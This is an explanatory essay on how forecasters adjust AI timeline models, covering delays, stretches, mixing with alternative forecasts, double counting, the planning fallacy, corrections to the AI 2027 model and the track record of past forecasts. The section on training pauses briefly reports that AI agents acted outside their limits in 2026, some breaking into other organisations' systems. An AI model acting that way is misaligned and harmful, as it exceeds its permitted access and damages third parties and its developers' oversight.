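Another way to judge an adjustment is to ask whether the forecaster can predict the next one. If he expects to move his average estimate earlier next month, he should move it now. Kokotajlo wrote in December that private information pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected his update in one to three months to go the same way, which it did. He may have put too much weight on the model and too little on what he already knew. But one correct guess about direction is weak evidence of that, because a forecaster can reasonably think a small move one way is likely if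 he also allows for an unlikely large move the other way.

The width of a forecast changes less regularly. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should reduce the uncertainty. One of the forecasters replied that uncertainty should fall on average but could rise if timelines turned out longer. Compute and the research workforce would be growing more slowly by then, so the same uncertainty about how much more progress AI needs would cover more years.

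### Delays, stretches and minimum times

"Adding something for data" can mean several operations, with very different effects. Write T for the wait in years that a model gives and T′ for the wait after adjustment:

delay: T′ = T + d

stretch: T′ = k × T

widening: T′ = M × (T / M)^s

minimum: T′ = the larger of T and m

Here M is the median wait, and s is greater than 1. The forecaster chooses d, k, s and m. A further operation, mixing, works on probabilities instead of waiting times:

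P = (1 − w) × P_model + w × P_other

where w is the weight on some other forecast.

The table applies each operation to the same invented model. The model's forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years, with a 10% chance within 2 years, a 50% chance within 5 and a 90% chance within 12.5. The other forecast in the last row is also a bell curve on that scale but is much broader, with 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 4, 20 and 100 years.

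| Operation | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Delay of 1.5 years | 3.5 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| Stretch by 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 16.3 |
| Widening with s = 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 19.8 |
| Minimum of 3 years, with 25% probability | 2.3 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Mixing with w = 0.25 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 29 |

A fixed delay makes sense for an obstacle that developers can only tackle after everything else is ready. Suppose they need eighteen months of recordings from people at work. If they start recording only after inventing a learning method for using them, every forecast date becomes eighteen months later. If they start now, the recording sets a minimum time and delays only the scenarios in which everything else would have been ready within eighteen months. A forecaster who adds a fixed number of years for data is assuming, perhaps without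 noticing, that developers will not prepare in advance.

A stretch suits an obstacle that slows every step, such as a continuing shortage of good tasks. Kokotajlo uses a stretch when he compares reality with *AI 2027*. The August update estimates that, depending on the measures and how one combines them, AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario ran from April 2025 to the Automated Coder at the start of 2027, or 1.75 years. At 75% of the pace, the same progress takes

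1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2.33 years

and ends in mid-2027. At 60%, it ends in early 2028. The 75% figure is the reason he moved his forecast one month earlier than the model. This stretch lengthens the scenario's schedule but shortened his own forecast, because the model gave a later date than the stretched scenario did.

A forecaster who distrusts a model without knowing which way it errs has a natural choice, which is to widen the distribution. This raises the chance of both very early and very late dates. In the table, it moves the 10th percentile from 2 years to 1.3. Kokotajlo made this kind of adjustment in December, when he raised both the chance of dramatic progress within a year and the chance of waiting for decades.

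An uncertain delay can also move a median by more than its own median. Suppose a model spreads the arrival date evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2035, so the median is the start of 2031. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that synthetic data works well and causes no delay, and a 40% chance that it disappoints and adds five years. The median delay is zero, but the median date moves to the start of 2033:

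0.6 × 6/8 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.5

By then, six of the eight years have passed if there is no delay, and one of the eight if there is. Lifland's comment about synthetic data describes this kind of risk. So "probably no delay" and "a median two years later" can both be correct.

### Lifland's long tail

None of the simple operations fully explains Lifland's December numbers. A fixed delay would move every percentile equally, but his median moved by about a year and a half and his 90th percentile by 23 years. Stretching every wait by the same factor does not fit either. He lengthened the median wait, counted from the end of 2025, from 4.9 years to 6.5, or by a third. The same stretch would put the 90th percentile at about 2074, but he put it at 2085.

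Part of the explanation may be slower growth later on. Lifland told AXRP that the growth of compute and of the research workforce would slow a lot in the 2030s and beyond if AGI had not arrived. Suppose a data bottleneck raises the effective compute needed by a factor of 40, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers need 1.6 more years. If growth has slowed to a factor of 1.25 a year, or roughly a tenth of an order of magnitude, they need more than 16. A forecaster who uses a single delay in years overlooks how much the delay depends on the growth rate.

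Mixing also produces the pattern. In the invented example, it moved the median by just over a year and the 90th percentile by more than sixteen years. It hardly changes the early part of the distribution. This is consistent with Lifland's remark that after his and Kokotajlo's medians had moved, their most likely years were still around 2028 or 2029.

### Takeoff and the direction of omissions

Halstead's clearest use of a minimum is in his forecast of takeoff, the time from the Automated Coder to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI research has more steps that must happen in order than the model includes, so he worries about unknown bottlenecks in the sequence. To adjust for them, he gives each simulated run a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum. If the unadjusted chance of a takeoff shorter than six months were 20%, the adjusted chance would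 be 15%.

He also set a maximum, because the model doesn't account for AI speeding up the design and production of chips. For each run, he drew a limit of two years, five years, ten years or none, with equal probability. A takeoff longer than ten years is possible only in runs with no limit, so its probability falls by three-quarters. The maximum removes far more of the slow outcomes than the minimum does of the fast ones.

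In December, Lifland also adjusted his takeoff forecast, raising the chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year from 26% to 30%, and in under three years from 43% to 60%. He thinks unknown limitations and mistakes, taken alone, should make takeoff slower, but he gives more weight to omissions he can name, chiefly the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. A forecaster can therefore reasonably lengthen the predicted time to the Automated Coder while shortening the predicted time from there to superintelligence.

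### The chance that the model is wrong

Mixing has a clear justification. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg argue that the probability an argument gives is only right if the argument is sound. The full probability of an event X is

P(X) = P(X if sound) × P(sound) + P(X if flawed) × P(flawed)

They were concerned with very unlikely disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate, so calculating that estimate more precisely would not help.

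A timeline's median is less sensitive to this problem, but its tail has the same weakness. If a model gives only a 3% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after 2050, while the alternative gives 40% and has a weight of 25%, the combined chance is

0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 40% = 12.25%

More than four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A forecaster's 90th percentile therefore mostly reflects what he would believe without his model, and refining the model does little to improve that estimate.

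Halstead's figures also fit a mixture. If the alternative gives 30% by January 2030 and 50% by January 2035, a weight of 25% produces

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

This is only an illustration. Halstead gives no formula and says the model's numbers feel too confident. He lists several influences the model leaves out, which point in different directions. Early results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 has matched human experts at judging research ideas in tasks with checkable answers, and he expects more spending on computing than he did when the group last updated its inputs. Both suggest an earlier date. He says unknown unknowns should move the median later. His final numbers suggest that general distrust of the model outweighed the specific reasons for an earlier date.

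The published figures cannot identify the weight. To lower a probability by 10 percentage points, the alternative must be lower than the model by 10 points divided by w:

| Weight on the alternative | Alternative's chance by January 2030 | Alternative's chance by January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (one-seventh) | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

Halstead's numbers could therefore come from someone who mostly trusts the model but whose alternative forecast gives human-level AI almost no chance, or from someone who gives the model even odds and whose alternative forecast is only mildly slower. These two people would disagree about almost everything after 2035 and would respond differently to evidence that the model has a bug. An adjustment is easier to criticise if the forecaster publishes the weight on the model and the alternative forecast separately.

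### Where the alternative forecast comes from

One candidate is a prior that ignores how capable today's AI systems are. Tom Davidson developed such priors in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He treats the search for AGI as a series of trials with an unknown chance of success. After n failed trials, the chance of success in the next one is

1 / (N + n)

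where 1/N is the chance assigned to the very first trial. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m / (N + n + m − 1). The priors are "semi-informative" because a forecaster sets N from general facts, such as how often ambitious research projects succeed, and leaves out evidence about how close the goal is.

If each calendar year since 1956, when AI research became a field, counts as one trial, there had been 70 failures by the end of 2025. With N set to 300, the chance of AGI is 4 in 373, or about 1%, by January 2030 and 9 in 378, or about 2%, by January 2035. Davidson also considered trials based on growth in research effort and computing, which give higher figures because both have grown quickly. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036.

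Giving the calendar-year prior a weight of one-seventh would turn Halstead's 70% and 90% into about 60% and 77%, close to his published figures. But this prior poorly describes what he should believe if his model fails. The Automated Coder is an easier milestone than AGI, and even if Halstead found a serious bug in his model, he would still know that AI now writes a great deal of working software. The alternative has to include everything the forecaster knows apart from the faulty model, so a prior this pessimistic is hard to defend except as a lower limit.

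Another candidate starts from the age of the trend. In a footnote to its December post, the AI Futures Project suggests that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. One formula with this property gives a trend of age a the following chance of lasting at least another t years:

a / (a + t)

METR's record of coding time horizons began in 2019, so at the end of 2025 it was almost seven years old. By this formula, it had a 58% chance of lasting another five years and a 22% chance of lasting another 25. The weight on the alternative should therefore grow as the forecast gets longer, whereas a fixed w gives the model as much weight in 2060 as in 2028. The group runs its simulations into the 2050s but also acknowledges that the probability of a dramatic divergence rises with time.

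The engineers' speed-up, which is now the group's favourite trend, does much worse on this test. The surveys of Anthropic employees behind it cover seven months, and the rule gives a trend of that age only a 25% chance of lasting the further 21 months required by Kokotajlo's simple extrapolation. The rule is crude, and the group also has longer records of other measures that have grown exponentially. The trend could also break by speeding up instead of slowing down. Still, a seven-month record can't support much confidence on its own.

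Forecasters can also use rival models as the alternative. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE both take their compute requirement from the method in Cotra's biological anchors report, then add a feedback loop in which AI automates research. With updated inputs, Davidson's model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE's median parameters give 2034. As the AI Futures Project describes them, the inputs to research in these models are the share of tasks that AI has automated, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments, but not data. Mixing in these models would protect against mistakes peculiar to one group's model, but it would do little about an omission that the models share. Correcting for that omission requires an alternative forecast in which data runs short.

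### Counting the same obstacle twice

A trend already reflects the obstacles that developers overcame during the period it covers. Halstead makes this point about AI systems' unreliable judgement and failure to follow users' aims. These problems have already reduced how much engineers gain from AI, so their effect "should already be priced into the uplift trend". The same applies to data. Between 2019 and 2025, developers filtered the web, ran short of the best text and began paying for training tasks, and METR's trend kept rising throughout. A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds a delay because data is hard to get counts some of the difficulty twice.

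Suppose the excess of the engineers' speed-up over 1 would double every four months if data were plentiful, but data problems stretch this to the five months that Kokotajlo uses. The 4.25 doublings in his extrapolation would then take about 17 months with plentiful data and 21 months at the observed rate. The four-month difference is real, but the extrapolation already includes it. Only a change in the size of the obstacle justifies a further delay:

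extra delay = number of doublings × (future doubling time − assumed doubling time)

If data problems get worse and the doubling time rises to six months, the extra delay is 4.25 × (6 − 5), or just over four months. If developers solve these problems and the doubling time falls to four months, the date moves earlier by the same amount.

A forecaster who makes this argument therefore needs a reason to expect data to be scarcer, compared with everything else, than it was during the measured period. The fixed stock of text is a reasonable one, because demand keeps growing and developers can clean the web only once. The high price of training tasks is a weaker reason, since developers were already paying it during that period. Tasks that take months and have no reliable grader could also be a larger obstacle than any in the measured period, but only if the Automated Coder needs practice on them.

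Forecasters can also build caution into their parameters. In the Anthropic surveys, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group raised this doubling time to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both sense slower growth. Over 4.25 doublings, the change from 3.5 to 5 months adds more than six months to the forecast before any formal adjustment. If their sense of slower growth comes partly from worry about data, a forecaster who also makes a separate allowance for data would count that worry twice.

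The opposite error is to extend a trend that was temporarily sped up, for example by a one-off switch to a new source of training data. Kokotajlo suspected in December that progress had sped up since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding RL. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to return towards its long-run average. If time horizons grow exponentially and his other parameters stay the same, the long-run trend gives an Automated Coder in 2034, while the recent doubling time of about four months gives 2030. That four-year gap is more than twice Lifland's combined adjustment for data and unknown mistakes.

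An allowance for data can also overlap with an allowance for unknown mistakes, depending on what the second is based on. Lifland bases his allowance for unknown mistakes on the errors in the *AI 2027* model, and none of the corrections the group later listed concerned data. His separate allowance for data therefore doesn't count any of those errors twice. A forecaster who based an allowance for unknown mistakes on every past delay in AI, including slow data collection for driverless cars, would have to subtract the part due to data before adding a separate allowance for it.

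Forecasters can also count evidence twice and become too confident. Kokotajlo narrowed his August forecast slightly because three methods, based on time horizons, the engineers' speed-up and company revenue, gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. He calls the methods independent. If each had a typical error of two years and the errors were independent, their average would have a typical error of about 1.2 years. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 1.9 years, hardly better than one method alone. The correlation is probably high. The same three people chose the parameters for each method, and the group admits that it may have subconsciously favoured its existing views, although its members mostly avoided looking at the results first. All three methods also rely on the same projections of compute and software progress, which have no separate term for data. If a data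 shortage slowed that progress, all three dates would be too early, so their agreement is almost no evidence that a data bottleneck won't occur.

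## Whether past surprises made AI later or sooner

Lifland adds time for unknown mistakes because an earlier model of his had some. Whether past surprises made things happen later or sooner than expected depends on what people were trying to predict. Large projects tend to finish late, but AI systems have reached some difficult goals years before most forecasters expected. A forecaster who lengthened every AI timeline because unforeseen obstacles usually cause delay would be overlooking those early results.

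### Why planned projects finish late

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 1994 experiment, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as possible. They actually took an average of 55.5 days, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

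Companies make similar mistakes. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in 2011 that 1,471 information technology projects had gone over budget by 27% on average. About one in six went over budget by 200% on average and over schedule by almost 70%.

A plan can also run late without any psychological bias. Suppose it has five steps, each with a 70% chance of taking 4 months and a 30% chance of taking 12. A planner who uses the most likely length for each step might promise the result in 20 months. But there is only a 17% chance that all five steps take 4 months, and the median total is 28 months.

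Hofstadter's law, a joke about this experience, is that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. One critic of *AI 2027* proposed it as a starting assumption for the scenario, which divides the building of superintelligence into a few milestones and estimates the difficulty of each. The law includes no figure for how much time to add. If AI timelines ran over by as much as the students' theses, a five-year wait would become 8.2 years. Taking the law literally would mean applying the same correction again, which would give 13.4 years, and then repeating it without end.

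One of the scenario's forecasters accepted that the criticism is reasonable to the extent that their method resembles planning. Part of the method did resemble planning, since one version of the AI 2027 model estimated a series of gaps between passing a benchmark and building a superhuman coder. The central estimates added up to about 24 months before any speed-up from AI, and an overrun like the students' would make that 40. The model did run simulations with a range of values for each gap, which solves the problem in the five-step example but doesn't correct for ranges that are all too optimistic.

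The argument is weaker against a forecast that extends the trend in METR's time horizons, because that trend already includes the delays before companies released their models.

Defenders of the scenario also argued that the law cancels out of estimates of how much AI speeds up research, because these compare AI with human researchers who face the same surprises. This is only partly right. The scenario calculates the time between two milestones as

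time = time human researchers would need ÷ speed-up from AI

If people would need four years for a step and AI makes research eight times faster, the step takes six months. If people would actually need 6.5 years, it takes about ten months, so underestimating human research time makes the forecast too short even when the speed-up is correct. Companies may also take time to start using a new AI system throughout their research, and the formula omits this delay.

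### What was wrong with the AI 2027 model

A computational physicist examined the model's code in 2025 and objected most strongly to one of its growth curves. On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters gave the curve a probability of roughly 40% and at first treated the 10% as exact.

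The critic also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. With so few data points, very different curves fit equally well. The critic fitted two curves with three parameters each. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

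Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent a typical run of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. But they defended using judgement where no data exists, and said that even someone who rejected the accelerating curve should put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. They also asked what better model the critic would use. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, according to the AI Futures Project.

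The group replaced the model in December. With Lifland's central parameter values, the old model's accelerating curve had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Years added |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 |
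| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 |
| Slower projected growth of compute and research staff | 1 |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 |

(Compared with the old model's ordinary exponential curve, which gave September 2028, the difference is 3.25 years.)

Only 0.6 of the five years came from measuring slower growth than expected in the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Most of the rest came from revising the model. For example, the old model overestimated early speed-ups from AI, about half because of a bug and half because it used a more optimistic method of filling in intermediate values.

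Data accounts for none of the five years, but neither version had a variable for it, so a change in the group's views on data could not have appeared in the list. Its absence is therefore not evidence that data is unimportant.

### Why biological anchors now looks too late

Cotra's 2020 forecast erred toward dates that were too late. Its median was around 2050, and according to Astral Codex Ten it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast made in 2026. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, but she left out the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress.

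Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers had reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because she suspected that researchers couldn't optimise directly for a system nobody had built and might have to solve several separate problems. Progress in leading AI systems turned out to be faster than the study had measured. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so there were fewer large savings left to find than on harder tasks.

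Her caution made the forecast worse. In the earlier example, human-level AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3. Changing only the figure for algorithms gives these dates:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.6 | 22 years |
| 1.7 (her source, unadjusted) | 4.7 | 18 years |
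| 3.0 (later estimate) | 8.3 | 13 years |

The forecaster allowed for unknown difficulties by adding nearly four years to a forecast that was already too slow. Her reasons were sensible, and someone making the same adjustment today could give similar ones.

Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model had the same error, because its growth rates were similar to Cotra's. Its feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox replaced the growth rates with measured ones in 2025, the model's forecast moved to 2030.

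These corrections establish what happened to compute and algorithms, but not when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody yet knows whether Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement was right. If the requirement is much larger than she thought, or if a lack of data keeps developers from using the compute well, her 2050 forecast could still prove more accurate than the corrected dates.

### Panels, markets and individual forecasters

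Crowds of forecasters have also moved towards earlier dates. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, the median date for the first truly general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that argues for acting on AI risk without waiting for a reliable date, cites these figures as evidence that AI keeps surprising people. But in July 2026, Metaculus's question on the first general AI system had a median of October 2032. The forecast became sixteen years earlier between 2021 and 2023 but hardly moved over the next three years, so the early surprises do not show that today's median is still too late.

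The page also reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43, so a single miss proves little. But other panels have made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

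The AI Futures Project has published how its members' median forecasts for the arrival of AGI changed. The table shows a selection. The April 2026 entries are based on the roughly 18-month shift that the group reported that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
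| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Over the whole period, both men's forecasts moved decades earlier. Lifland therefore gives Hofstadter's law little weight, because following it in 2022 would have put his forecast further from what he now believes. But he is again judging an old forecast by a newer opinion. Kokotajlo's first two figures are also rough reconstructions from his probabilities for 2040. His November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so part of the twenty-year jump that year may reflect a change of question.

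Since 2024, changes in timelines have been smaller and have gone both ways. According to podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), timelines across the field became much shorter in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, but by the end of the year many were longer than before those models appeared. A forecaster who relied only on the changes from 2021 to 2024 would have expected timelines to shorten again, and would have been wrong in the second half of 2025.

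In early 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again. After METR published new measurements, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, this lower requirement alone moves the date about six months earlier.

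The METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, prompted more revisions. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and attributed most of the faster pace to help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's reaction that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Others were less convinced, partly because of Anthropic's redactions. Cotra, who now works at METR, said the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

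Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of these forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, forecasters were still reacting too slowly in 2026. But he puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and warns that small differences in acceleration can change such dates dramatically.

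### Pauses in training

Some surprises unrelated to data shortages slowed AI development in 2026. After AI agents acted outside their limits, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems, companies stopped some of their training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and it held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic reported that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

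In September OpenAI announced a further pause, which covered training its most capable models to use tools. The company said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it set no end date.

A two-week pause is only about 2% of a two-year wait, and other research can continue during it. Repeated pauses would matter more. If a company stopped training for one month after every four months of training, the same amount of training would take 25% longer. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts exclude such delays because they assume the fastest technically feasible progress. Mowshowitz notes that timelines would also lengthen if governments or groups of companies agreed to slow down.

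### Projects, benchmarks and practical use

Much of the disagreement about past surprises comes from comparing AI with different kinds of events.

| What people forecast | Examples | Usual surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a planned project | Student theses, company software | Later than planned |
| Reaching a benchmark score | Mathematical Olympiad gold | Sooner than expected in recent years |
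| Broad practical use | Driverless cars | Often later than expected |

The same AI system can be ahead of a forecast about benchmarks and behind one about practical use. A benchmark has a fixed set of problems and a clear way to mark answers, so developers can work directly towards a higher score. Practical use depends on every part of a job, including the parts nobody tests. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in early 2026, it put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, based mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The speed-up that engineers got from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had implied for that date. But the revenue of the leading AI companies, which also depends on people finding AI useful, later rose above the scenario's prediction.

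A forecaster at Redwood Research estimates an equally large spread among software tasks. He had underestimated AI on tasks that are easy and cheap to check, which are the ones developers can most easily build graders for. He had expected AI's time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but he now thinks it is about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, he puts the horizon at a half to a third of METR's figure.

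He also thinks the gap between METR's tasks and company work is not growing quickly. Naam disagrees. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's chart had predicted. If the gap is widening, forecasters who use the chart to date practical milestones should add time, and add more for later milestones. But five months at one company is a short record, and the mix of tasks employees gave to AI may have changed during that period.

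Human-level AI does not fit neatly into any one of these kinds. The Automated Coder is a practical milestone because it concerns what a company would be willing to give up, but it also resembles a benchmark because the company can test most of the code. AI that can take over every occupation is much more like the driverless car.

The METR report has a similar limitation in the other direction. Its estimate that the pace doubled comes from scores on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones notes. Those scores are good evidence that AI will pass the next tests sooner than the old trend suggested, but weaker evidence about poorly specified work, where a shortage of good training tasks is most likely.

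Forecasts of obstacles can also be wrong. A 2022 forecast had high-quality text running out around 2024, but developers found a way around that limit, and this surprise favoured earlier dates for human-level AI. A forecaster who counts unexpected obstacles but not unexpected solutions will overestimate delay.

### How few forecasts have resolved

Very few dated forecasts of human-level AI have reached their target dates. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. His first forecast allowed 22 years, but 38 have already passed, so the full wait will be at least 1.7 times as long as he first predicted.

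*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* nevertheless says the method used by Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, has a surprisingly good record compared with what most of their contemporaries would have predicted. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Those dates have not passed yet, so this assessment depends on current forecasts being roughly right.

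Counting only the forecasts that have come due gives a biased answer to whether human-level AI tends to arrive later or sooner than predicted. Suppose 101 people in 2000 had each named a different year from 2010 to 2110 for its arrival. By the end of 2026, 17 of those years would have passed without it, so those 17 forecasts would have been too early. The other 84 could not yet have been shown wrong. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast known to have failed will have been too early, even if most forecasts are too late.

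Predictions about intermediate steps don't have this problem, because they can turn out wrong in either direction before the final milestone arrives. These steps include growth in compute, benchmark scores and the speed-up engineers get from AI. Cotra's growth rates were too low, while *AI 2027* was too optimistic about the speed-up. These results help correct particular inputs to a model, but they don't give a general rule for how many years to add for things nobody has thought of.

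Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives it about a 6% chance, using a more precise definition than Anthropic's. If the date passes without such a system, Anthropic will have been too optimistic, but anyone who accepted the 6% estimate will have learned almost nothing new. They would learn far more if the prediction came true, because they had considered that very unlikely.
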